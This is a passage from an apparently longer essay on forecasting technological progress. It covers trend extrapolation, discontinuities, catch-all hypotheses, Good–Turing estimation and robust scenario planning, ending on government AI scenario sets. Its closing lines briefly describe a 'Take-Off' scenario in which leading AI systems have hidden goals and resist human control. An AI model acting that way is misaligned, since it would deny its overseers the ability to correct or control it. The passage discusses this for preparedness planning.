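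Extra information can even make forecasts worse. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tried to predict the years in which the best electronic components would improve sharply, across 204 capabilities such as the clock speed of memory chips. Their basic model used four facts about each capability's own history. They then added twenty facts about the surrounding market that might plausibly matter, including competition between manufacturers and the number of new products. At least with the statistical models they used, this made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years they tested.

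### Small steps and large ones

The insurer's reasoning works because there are many houses and they mostly burn independently. Trends are dependable for a similar reason when progress consists of many small, independent improvements.

Suppose engineers are working on a hundred improvements, each of which has an even chance of success and would raise performance by 1%. If all of them worked, performance would rise 2.7-fold. A forecaster who doesn't know what any of the improvements are can still expect half of them to work and predict a 1.64-fold rise. Nearly three times in four, between 45 and 55 will work, and performance will rise between 1.56-fold and 1.73-fold.

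If the engineers instead have a single project that would raise performance 2.7-fold, also with an even chance of success, the expected gain on the logarithmic scale is the same, but performance will either rise 2.7-fold or not at all. A forecast of 1.64-fold is certain to be wrong, and the forecaster now needs to know about the project. A hundred improvements can also fail together if they share a weak point, such as a single research budget that could be cut.

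Some evidence suggests that progress is often lumpy. In a closer look at 29 hand-picked capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong counted 63 episodes of substantial advance, meaning a rise of at least 26% in a year, and 49 of them lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with such an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the gain on average. The 79% is less striking than it looks, because a period that has to begin with a big year will usually have most of its gain in that year, even if big years come at random. These capabilities are also single features of single components, and the price of a whole computer can fall smoothly if its parts improve in jerks at different times.

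A physical limit can also end a trend, sometimes in only one part of a technology. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) split the cost of wind power into its components. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the remaining investment costs, for installation, permits and other equipment, have not fallen at all, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. The falling total hid this difference. If each part makes up half the total at the start, the total falls by 2% in the first year. At that rate it would reach 55% of its starting level after thirty years, but it reaches only 65%, and it can never go below 50%. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour for this reason.

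Finally, the thing being measured can change while its name stays the same. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which got much better as well as cheaper, so their price alone understates the progress. Regulation that makes power stations cleaner can also raise the cost of their electricity, which looks like a loss of progress in a series that records only that cost.

As a partial safeguard, Sarma and colleagues suggest comparing several independent trends and being less confident when they diverge. This would have helped forecasters of wind power, but only if they already had separate figures for turbines and installation.

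### How often progress jumps

The case for trends would be weaker if large jumps were common. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for such jumps. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the group hoped to learn how likely abrupt progress in AI might be. Its researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

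AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump that put progress ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend, and 15 had at least one jump of a century or more. Many of these jumps were measured against sparse or messy data, so a researcher judged which ones broke clearly with an established trend. Ten events with jumps of over a century passed this test. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the first nuclear weapons put the energy per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. On average, these large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

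AI Impacts found its cases in a way that makes jumps look more common than they are. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for examples and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They then pursued the cases that looked promising and had data. They followed no formal procedure and were trying to find jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, clear jump, and AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general. It also notes that the researchers may have missed some jumps because they examined some trends over only short periods.

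The forecaster Nuño Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less biased sample of 50 technologies, taken from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had shown a big jump, and guessed that a third of these would survive a stricter examination, which would leave 8%. His judgements are rough because they rest mostly on reading each technology's Wikipedia article. An AI Impacts researcher also pointed out that some of the entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, and that a broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. The two counts suggest that large jumps are uncommon, but not so rare that a forecaster can ignore them when extending a trend for decades.

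Whether a technology appears to jump ahead of the earlier trend depends partly on how the researcher draws that trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. The choice of measure matters at least as much. For example, AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per dollar.

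AI Impacts separated measures of a single product feature, such as the height of a building, from measures of product performance, which are closer to what the product is for, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Thirteen of the 16 feature trends contained a jump of at least ten years' progress, compared with two of the six performance trends. A builder with enough money can put up a tower far taller than any other, whereas making a whole industry more productive takes many people and many changes. The sample is small and skewed, but it suggests that forecasters would do better to extrapolate a measure of what people want from a technology than a measure of one of its features.

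### Solar power and the limits of a good trend

Progress that looks smooth on a graph can still be sudden for most of the people it affects. One commenter on Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. A trend can give warning only if someone is watching the right series and understands what it means.

The cost of solar power followed a reliable trend, but few people acted on it. The first practical use of solar cells was to power the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, two years after the first commercial nuclear power station opened. In 2013 dollars, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Over roughly the same period, the cost of nuclear electricity doubled or tripled, while the cost of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Experts did not foresee the difference. Farmer and Lafond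 note that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

Official projections of solar costs were wrong in the other direction. Many came from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and climate on a large scale and feature in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. Baumgärtner and Farmer say these models used to overestimate the future cost of renewable energy substantially, while simple extrapolations did quite well. A few people published such extrapolations early on, but they had little influence. Newer projections are closer to the trend, but in a set of about 570 scenarios, 85% still had solar investment costs in 2040 above Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast. Much of the gap comes from scenarios that start with out-of-date prices. Several scenarios have less solar capacity in 2040 than the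 world has already installed.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast can now be checked. They had 33 yearly changes, an average fall of 10% a year and a K of 0.15. Their figures imply a central forecast for 2023 of about 30 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a one-standard-deviation range of 15 to 62 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical 2023 cost of 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents in 2013 dollars, which is well inside that range. This is only one technology, and Farmer and Lafond picked it partly because it was improving quickly, but they did make the forecast in advance.

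Extrapolation was right about the price of solar panels but less accurate about how much energy they would supply. In 2014 the International Energy Agency's scenario for high use of renewables had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond pointed out that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of all the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 solar generated about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the energy people use. The extrapolation for 2027 was therefore much too high, though the agency's scenario for 2050 now looks much too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and they gave no error range for production.

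Even the price of panels has become a poorer guide to the price of solar electricity. By 2023 the other costs of building a solar farm, such as wiring, labour and permits, were $300 to $900 per kilowatt, depending on the country, compared with $260 for the panels. These costs happened to fall at about the same 12% a year as the panels, so people who tracked only panel prices were not badly misled, though a similar approach to wind power would have misled them badly. Interest rates also matter because the owner of a solar farm pays for nearly all of it at the start, and differences in the cost of borrowing explain about a quarter of the variation in solar costs between countries.

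Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the trends continue, compared with $43 for wind. If the growth of solar slows, as it must at some point, they expect it to cost $12 to $15. Either would be very cheap, but these are average costs over a year. A grid operator also has to supply electricity on a winter evening, and the cost of doing that depends heavily on storage. A forecast based on the solar trend could be exactly right about 2050 and still not show that battery prices matter.

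## The case for reserving probability for what nobody has thought of

A forecaster who suspects she has overlooked an important development can assign some of her probability to "something else". The usual rules of probability don't obviously allow for this, even though it seems like common sense.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesian reasoning, the standard way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, starts with a list of hypotheses. The forecaster divides 100% probability among them. When she observes something, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The rescaling makes sense only if one of the hypotheses on the list is true.

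Suppose a forecaster considers two accounts of how fast a technology is improving, slow and moderate, and gives each 50%. Over the next year, the technology improves by an amount that had a 0.1% chance on the slow account and a 2% chance on the moderate one. After rescaling, she is about 95% confident that progress is moderate, even though that account also made the improvement very unlikely. The obvious explanation is that progress is fast. But leaving fast progress off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, because the method only multiplies the probabilities she started with.

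The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate, in 1970, of adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true. The list is then complete by definition. However, the catch-all makes no predictions, so nobody can say how likely an event is if the catch-all is true. Suppose the forecaster gives 80% to her listed hypotheses, which together give some event a 60% chance, and 20% to the catch-all. If x is the chance of the event when the truth is something nobody has conceived, then

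P(event) = 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × x = 0.48 + 0.20x.

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the event's probability lies between 48% and 68%. The range is always as wide as the reserve. She could get a single figure by assuming that x is also 60%, but the answer would then be 60%, the same as without the reserve.

A catch-all also makes it harder to learn from evidence. Suppose the earlier example had started with 40% on slow progress, 40% on moderate progress and 20% on the catch-all. The surprising improvement would still favour moderate over slow progress by 20 to 1. But the catch-all's probability could end up anywhere from zero to 96%, depending on how likely the improvement was if the truth is something nobody has thought of.

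The statistician George Barnard raised this difficulty with Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, in a discussion published in 1962. In remarks reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), Barnard said "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Once we allow for a hypothesis we haven't thought of, we no longer know what the probabilities should add up to, and Barnard saw no remaining advantage in probabilities over likelihoods, which only compare hypotheses by how well they predicted the evidence. His position is reasonable for a scientist choosing between theories, but a forecaster needs the chance of an event, which a ratio of 20 to 1 between two hypotheses does not give.

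Fitelson and Thomason (2008) showed in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* that leaving out even a very small catch-all can cause a large error. Suppose a forecaster gives her main theory 90% and its known rivals 9.9%, which leaves 0.1% for unknown rivals. She then observes something that had one chance in 10,000 if a known rival was true but was certain if an unknown one was. If she considers only the known rivals, she will conclude that the observation had one chance in 10,000 if her main theory is false, when the correct figure is about one in 100. A small catch-all matters most when everything on the list makes an event very unlikely, as with the 0.4% estimate for AGI by 2043.

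The reserve also grows as a forecaster rules things out. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses a catch-all to analyse eliminative inference, in which people reject theories until one remains and then accept it. Suppose an engineer sees three ways to build a device, gives each a 30% chance of being the one that succeeds, and keeps 10% as a catch-all for a way she hasn't thought of. Experiments then rule out two of the three. If the results have no bearing on the third design or the catch-all, the third design now has 75% and the catch-all 25%. She should be more open to an unknown design than when she started, even though she has learned a good deal about the known ones.

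The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all is well defined. "None of the above" means everything else in the full set of possibilities, and someone who can't describe some of those possibilities has no grasp of the full set. In their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, they allow a more modest "subjective catch-all", which covers a broad class of things the person suspects she is missing. People often use such vague categories, as when someone deciding whether to cycle to work allows for "some unusual road incident" without considering collisions and swooping magpies separately. I think the modest version is enough for forecasting, since a forecaster can suspect that a list of ten developments is too short without knowing the full set of possibilities.

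### When a new possibility appears

Sooner or later a forecaster thinks of a new possibility, which philosophers and economists call awareness growth, and she has to assign it some probability. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, you expect the local cinema to show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If you then realise that it might show a drama, you have added a possibility to the old ones, which they call expansion. If you realise instead that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, you have split each old possibility in two, which they call refinement.

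*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models both kinds of growth as the result of discoveries about actions and their consequences. A state of the world specifies the consequence of every action. With two actions and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, adding five new states to the old four. Discovering a third action instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two according to the new action's consequence. Columbus allowed for shipwreck and for reaching India but not for finding a new continent, which was a new consequence. The invention of option trading gave investors a new action with familiar consequences, gaining or losing money.

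People can also discover a link between an action and a consequence when they already knew about both. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but had not thought that one contributed to the other.

Under Karni and Vierø's rule for revising probabilities, a forecaster who adds a new hypothesis should reduce the probabilities of the old ones proportionally. If she gave two hypotheses 75% and 25% and now gives a third 20%, she should lower the first two to 60% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to one. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism because it reverses ordinary learning, in which a forecaster rules out some hypotheses and raises the probabilities of the rest proportionally. The rule does not determine how much probability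 the new hypothesis should get, so the forecaster has to choose the 20% herself.

The rule works well when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies it to sampling, where someone draws objects one at a time and occasionally finds a kind she has never seen. For example, a birdwatcher who spots her first nightingale has no reason to change her view that sparrows are twice as common as robins.

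Steele and Stefánsson object that a new idea often does affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. Once you consider this, you think an affair is less likely compared with an innocent friendship, though you have seen nothing new. Einstein's special theory of relativity also changed what physicists believed about older questions, such as whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light.

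Defenders of the rule can say that such cases involve two steps. First you become aware of the party, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then you learn something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, since no new evidence prompts it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates the change in which possibilities a person recognises from the assignment of probabilities to them, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second.

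I expect the objection to apply often in technology, because inventions share parts and infrastructure. Suppose a forecaster in 1875 gives gas lamps a 75% chance of lighting most city streets in 1900 and electric arc lamps 25%. She then hears of a glowing filament in a glass bulb, which would also suit homes, and gives it 20%. Reverse Bayesianism leaves gas with 60% and arc lamps with 20%. But if cities lay cables for the bulbs, arc lamps become cheaper to run, so she might sensibly settle on 50% for gas and 30% for arc lamps. The proportional rule is a good starting point, but a forecaster should check whether the new possibility changes the odds between the old hypotheses.

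She can also prepare for ideas she hasn't had yet. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle called Awareness Reflection, which says that her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold once she has thought of more possibilities. For example, a builder who has found that each unforeseen complication lengthens the job should add time to his estimate now, before he knows what the next one is. If he expects the surprises to balance out, he should leave his estimate as it is.

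### How large the reserve should be

Some people set the reserve by judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, over the next hundred years. He gives 1 in 30 to human-made risks that nobody has foreseen, the same as he gives to engineered pandemics. Because the figure is explicit, readers can disagree with it, but it is hard to see what evidence would favour 1 in 30 over 1 in 100.

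Statisticians have a way to base a reserve on counts, at least in simpler problems. Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, asks how to estimate the chance that the next bird in your garden will be a blackbird if 58 of the first 1,000 were. The obvious answer, 5.8%, is slightly too high. If we treat every species this way, the species already seen account for 100% of the probability, and nothing is left for a nightingale that visits occasionally but hasn't turned up yet. The method in Good (1953), *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, which owes a good deal to Alan Turing, fixes this. The chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is about

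n₁ / N,

where N is the number of cases so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose an analyst collects 40 developments that changed the course of various technologies and sorts them by kind, such as a cheaper material, a change in the law or an unexpected group of users. Six of the developments are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next important development will be of a kind not on her list is then 6/40, or 15%. This estimate comes from removing each development in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 39. For the six one-off developments it does not, so a forecaster who had seen only the other 39 would have met a new kind in 6 of the 40 cases.

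If five important developments are coming and each has a 15% chance of being new in kind, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be.

The method does well when its assumptions hold. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* describes a simulation that drew 100 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and repeated this five times. The formula's estimates of the chance that the next number would be new ranged from 84% to 96%, and the true chance was just over 90% each time. Estimates of how many numbers there were to draw from were much worse, ranging from 575 to 2,450. A forecaster can sometimes estimate the chance of a surprise without knowing how much remains undiscovered, which, as Rescher said, is hard to tell.

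Unlike birds or numbers, technological developments do not come already labeled, so the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst sorts them. If she uses broad categories, every development will share a category with another and the estimate falls to zero. If she describes each one in full detail, all 40 will be unique and the estimate rises to 100%. Even with sensible categories, two more or two fewer developments that are alone in their category would move the estimate to 20% or 10%. Good's method also assumes a random sample, but people remember some developments much better than others.

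A deeper problem with applying the method to invention is that new technology creates new kinds of development. The method assumes that every kind already exists and turns up at a steady rate, so that a kind nobody has seen is merely rare. Before there were computers, a computer virus was impossible rather than rare, and no list of earlier developments could have indicated how soon viruses would become common. A mature field might have hardly any one-off developments on record, so the method would give a low estimate for unseen kinds just before an invention creates a dozen of them.

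The analyst can at least look for signs of this by noting when each kind first appeared. New kinds should become rarer as her list grows, as a birdwatcher adds fewer species in her tenth year than in her first. If new kinds keep appearing at least as often as they did at the start, the population is probably changing and 15% is too low. She could also count how often published forecasts in the same field left out something that mattered, which measures more directly what forecasters miss.

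### Reserves in AI forecasts

Some AI forecasters have set aside probability in case their model was wrong. Cotra's 2020 model used six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. She gave the six a combined 90% and left 10% for the possibility that none was right. This was sensible, but it did not cover her separate assumptions about the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which proved too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept 20% for unusual computing needs, which also covered only one part of their model.

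A forecaster who reserves 10% for "something else" should spread it over early arrival dates as well as late ones, unless she has reason to think that unforeseen obstacles and unforeseen shortcuts are not equally likely. If she adds none of it to the chance of arrival in any particular year, she is in effect assuming that every surprise will be an obstacle, even though an unforeseen shortcut would bring the date forward.

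Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published a timelines forecast in 2025 alongside the scenario *AI 2027*. They reported their models' results and then gave separate forecasts adjusted for factors outside the models. Lifland's median for an AI system that could outdo the best human programmers was 2028 in the more detailed model and 2030 after the adjustment. This kind of adjustment applies to the whole model rather than one input. Readers can see how large it is, but not how much of the two years is for omissions Lifland could name and how much is for those he couldn't.

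### Acting on an incomplete list

Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can make reasonable decisions even when they know their list of possibilities is incomplete. Their main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it at anywhere near the scale needed, and even the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative accepts that most of its possible side effects are unknown. Steele and Stefánsson say that a policymaker could prefer to use it in every situation she can describe and still reasonably decide against it.

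For example, suppose the policymaker gives 80% to the situations on her list, in which spraying is better than not spraying by 10 units on average, and 20% to something unlisted, in which she expects spraying to be worse by 50. The overall value of spraying is 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 50 = −2, so she decides against it. With the same figures for the listed situations, anyone who decides against spraying is assuming that it would be worse by more than 40 units on average in the unlisted ones, which gives critics a specific number to dispute. Karni and Vierø (2014) developed a formal theory along these lines, in which a person's choices reveal both how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence and how good or bad she expects it to be.

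The weakness of this approach is that it can justify almost any decision. A policymaker can set the unlisted value at −30 if she wants to spray, or at −60 if she doesn't. She can't support either number by pointing to specific outcomes, because by assumption she doesn't know what they are.

Some people draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from this, especially about attempts to improve the very long-run future. In a 2021 talk, Roussos suggested that we are probably not aware of the most significant long-run effects of our actions. Anthony DiGiovanni developed the worry in a series of essays in 2025 and summarised it in *Cluelessness* (2026). He argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however far away or far in the future, have no reason to expect one action to have better consequences overall than another, and so can't prefer it on those grounds. This is because they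 can't describe most of the relevant futures, and considerations they overlooked have repeatedly made an apparently good action look bad.

In the spraying example, DiGiovanni would object to using any single figure for the unlisted situations. If their value could be anywhere from −100 to +100, the overall value of spraying lies between −12 and +28, and the policymaker can't say whether spraying is better than not spraying. On DiGiovanni's view, assuming that unknown good and bad effects cancel out mistakes ignorance about the balance for evidence that the balance is even. The conclusion depends on the width of the range. If the unlisted value lies between −30 and +30, the overall value is between +2 and +14, and spraying is better.

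Whether anything can narrow the range therefore matters. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* notes that DiGiovanni's standard concerns what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that we may be able to infer this indirectly. A novice at chess can expect a grandmaster's move to be better than her own without seeing why. We have indirect evidence of this sort for some decisions. In the 1920s Australians successfully used a moth to destroy prickly pear, an invasive cactus, but some other species they introduced to control pests did serious damage. Someone proposing a new release can count how often earlier ones went wrong in ways their sponsors had not anticipated.

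Nobody has a comparable record for actions meant to affect people in a million years, so DiGiovanni's argument is hard to answer there. It is much less of a problem for a government planning ten or twenty years ahead, which can check how similar plans turned out and does not have to add up consequences for all time. That government has reason to use wider ranges than its models produce and to prefer plans it can reverse. Unknown effects can also count in favour of a decision. When Iceland opened its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal would have done as well, and nobody involved knew that avoiding coal would help the climate.

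A policymaker can prefer reversible plans without guessing what the surprise will be. Suppose the policymaker who expects unlisted effects to make spraying worse by 50 can first run a small trial, which lowers the plan's value by 1 but would reveal whether she is in one of the unlisted situations. She then sprays on a large scale only if the trial finds nothing unexpected, and her plan is worth 0.80 × 10 − 1 = 7, compared with −2 for spraying at once. The trial is worth much less if the unknown effects appear only at full scale or after many years, as they might with the climate.

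## The case for planning across a wide range of scenarios

A small trial is one way to act without relying on a forecast. A more general way is to describe many different futures and look for a plan that would work acceptably in most of them. The oil company Shell made this kind of planning famous. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that ranged from oil producers restricting supply to uninterrupted economic growth. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's managers had already thought through something similar. People retell this story because the exercise succeeded, so it is weak evidence that such exercises usually do. It does show that managers can prepare for an event without first agreeing that it is likely.

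### Testing a plan until it fails

In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate by electrical transmission. Another thought three hours would count as a long day's work. Nobody at the time could tell which of them to believe. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, conclude from this that any single vision of the distant future will almost certainly be wrong, but that a varied collection may contain something close to the truth. (All three were researchers at RAND, and this Popper is Steven, not Karl.)

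Robust decision making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty, including cases where people cannot agree on how good or bad an outcome would be. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Analysts first list the actions available, the uncertain factors that decision-makers can't control, the ways these might interact, and the measures different people would use to judge the results. A computer simulation combines them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios. Someone proposes a plan, the computer searches for scenarios in which it does badly, and the analysts revise it and search again. They compare plans by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in the same scenario. A plan is robust if it has little regret in almost every scenario, even if it is never the best.

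Lempert and colleagues tested policies on economic growth and pollution across many scenarios for the twenty-first century, in a world divided into a rich North and a poor South. None of their fixed policies did well across the whole range. They then tried a policy called No Increase, which set a pollution target for 2010 and required governments to meet it whatever the cost. It looked robust at first. To find its worst case, they ran computer searches from 500 random starting points, which produced 1,502 scenarios, and discarded those with implausible population figures. In the worst of the remaining 665, reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the target wrecked the Southern economy. On one measure of human welfare and the environment, No Increase scored −7 and the best alternative scored 6, so its regret, the gap between the two scores,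 was 13.

The next plan, Safety Valve, kept the target but let governments relax it if the annual cost passed 1% of national income. Nobody had to forecast the cost, because the governments had agreed in advance what they would do if it turned out to be high. The 1% threshold is a signpost, and plans with signposts often work in more futures than fixed plans do.

The computer still found a future in which Safety Valve failed. Pollution kept growing and waves of epidemics devastated the Southern population. Safety Valve scored −10, compared with −2 for the best alternative. Southern governments in this future placed no value on their people's health, which Lempert and colleagues considered perverse. They suggest that participants in a real exercise might exclude this future, correct the simulation, or add policies such as public health programmes, since none of the policies they had tried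 worked well there. They also asked RAND colleagues, standing in for the interested parties, to imagine sharp breaks with current trends, and tested the plan against those.

The analysis produces a plan and a description of the futures in which that plan would still fail. Policymakers then have to decide whether those futures are worth guarding against.

A large number of scenarios can still cover only a narrow range. A simulation with two uncertain factors and a thousand values for each gives a million scenarios, but none in which a third factor matters. Lempert and colleagues hoped that a diverse enough collection would include a useful approximation of the actual future. That depends on which factors the modelers thought to include, so the method makes the relevance problem easier to manage but does not remove it.

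### How the range decides the choice

Suppose a health ministry has two ways to spend its pandemic budget. The narrow plan buys influenza drugs and vaccines, and the flexible plan pays for general testing and hospital capacity. The ministry considers three futures and scores each plan out of 12.

| | Mild influenza | Severe influenza | New virus that spreads without symptoms | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
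| Narrow plan, score | 10 | 9 | 2 | |
| Flexible plan, score | 7 | 7 | 6 | |
| Narrow plan, regret | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Flexible plan, regret | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the ministry wants to make its largest regret as small as possible, it should pick the flexible plan. But if it leaves the new virus off its list of futures, the narrow plan has no regret, the flexible plan's largest regret is still 3, and the ministry should pick the narrow plan by the same rule. The choice depends on whether the list includes the virus, even though none of the scores has changed.

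Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19.

The rule also leaves out how likely each future is. If the ministry considers the two kinds of influenza equally likely, the flexible plan has the higher average score only when the chance of a new virus is above about 38%. At 10%, the narrow plan averages 8.75 and the flexible plan 6.9. A ministry that still chooses the flexible plan gives up almost two points on average to avoid a bad result it considers unlikely. This may be sensible if a score of 2 stands for many thousands of deaths, though 2 may then be too high a score. Lempert and colleagues suggest bringing in probabilities late, by asking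 how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. Here the threshold is about 38%, and officials who can't agree on the chance of a new virus may still agree on whether it is above or below that.

The ministry's choice depends on which plans it compares as well as which futures it considers. Suppose it also considers stockpiling a vaccine for one mild strain, which would score 12 in the first future and 0 in the others. This plan's largest regret is 9, so the ministry won't choose it. But it raises the best possible score for mild influenza to 12, which raises the flexible plan's largest regret to 5 while the narrow plan's stays at 4. Adding a plan the ministry would reject has therefore switched its choice to the narrow plan. A simpler rule avoids this by accepting any plan that scores at least 5 in every future. The flexible plan passes and the narrow plan fails, with or without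 the vaccine. The ministry must still include the third future, since both plans would pass without it.

### How to build a range

Mengesha and colleagues argue that ranking threats by likelihood and impact, then preparing for those at the top, works badly for AI, because the estimates are so uncertain and even the most probable scenario is unlikely to unfold as described. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year, which excludes many of the novel risks that planners would most like to consider.

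Mengesha and colleagues instead chose their axes before writing any scenarios. An axis is a factor with two poles. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the three axes were whether anyone intends the outcome, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three axes give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, aiming for variety rather than likelihood. When several fitted, they kept the more severe. They did the same for loss of control over AI, concentration of power and AI-assisted biological threats.

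Eight scenarios in each of four classes should make 32. However, Mengesha and colleagues say the full grid has 28, and they compare 29 with the British government's own scenarios, so they do not seem to have filled every combination.

They then considered which capabilities a government would need in each scenario, defining a capability as an action and its target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. For each capability, they judged whether the scenario called for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored how effective it would be and how much harm it might do.

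Coordination between institutions and between countries ranked near the top under most of the rules tested for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Containing deployment ranked first under that rule, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%. If the general pattern holds, a government could start improving coordination before deciding how much risk to accept.

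The evidence for it is thin. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team scored each one itself, at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues present the rankings as illustrations and acknowledge that another team would have chosen different axes. They also point out that weighting every scenario equally is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios then determines the result.

Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the United States used in the mid-2000s concerned terrorism. The other three were pandemic influenza, an earthquake and a hurricane. If a planner ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help, a capability useful only against terrorism scores 80%, and one useful only in the other three scores 20%, however often hurricanes occur. If the planners had declared an axis for whether anyone intended the harm and written equal numbers of scenarios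 for each half, about half of the scenarios would have been accidents or natural disasters. Declaring axes makes such an imbalance easy to see, but it does not help with a factor that nobody proposed as an axis.

Software can cover more combinations than a workshop, which usually produces three to five narratives. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program, Polyscene, that starts from a description of the actors and what they can do to one another. It returns one scenario for each distinct outcome the actors can reach within a set number of events, without ranking the outcomes by likelihood. The researchers gave it six countries as they stood in January 2021 and a limit of five events. Across the eight scenarios it produced, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. The three pairs that actually went to war by January 2026 were all among those five.

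Someone choosing five pairs at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But Abdelwahed and colleagues published in 2026, and knowing what had happened could have influenced their choice of countries and rules, even if they tried to avoid it. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from late 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The program can find combinations that people would overlook, but only among the kinds of event already described to it.

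### What the AI scenario sets leave out

Governments already have several sets of AI scenarios for testing their plans. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five worlds that differ in how capable AI is, how many companies and countries have it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far nations cooperate. In one, Slow Burn, progress slows and AI has modest economic effects. In another, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the leading systems have hidden goals and resist human control.

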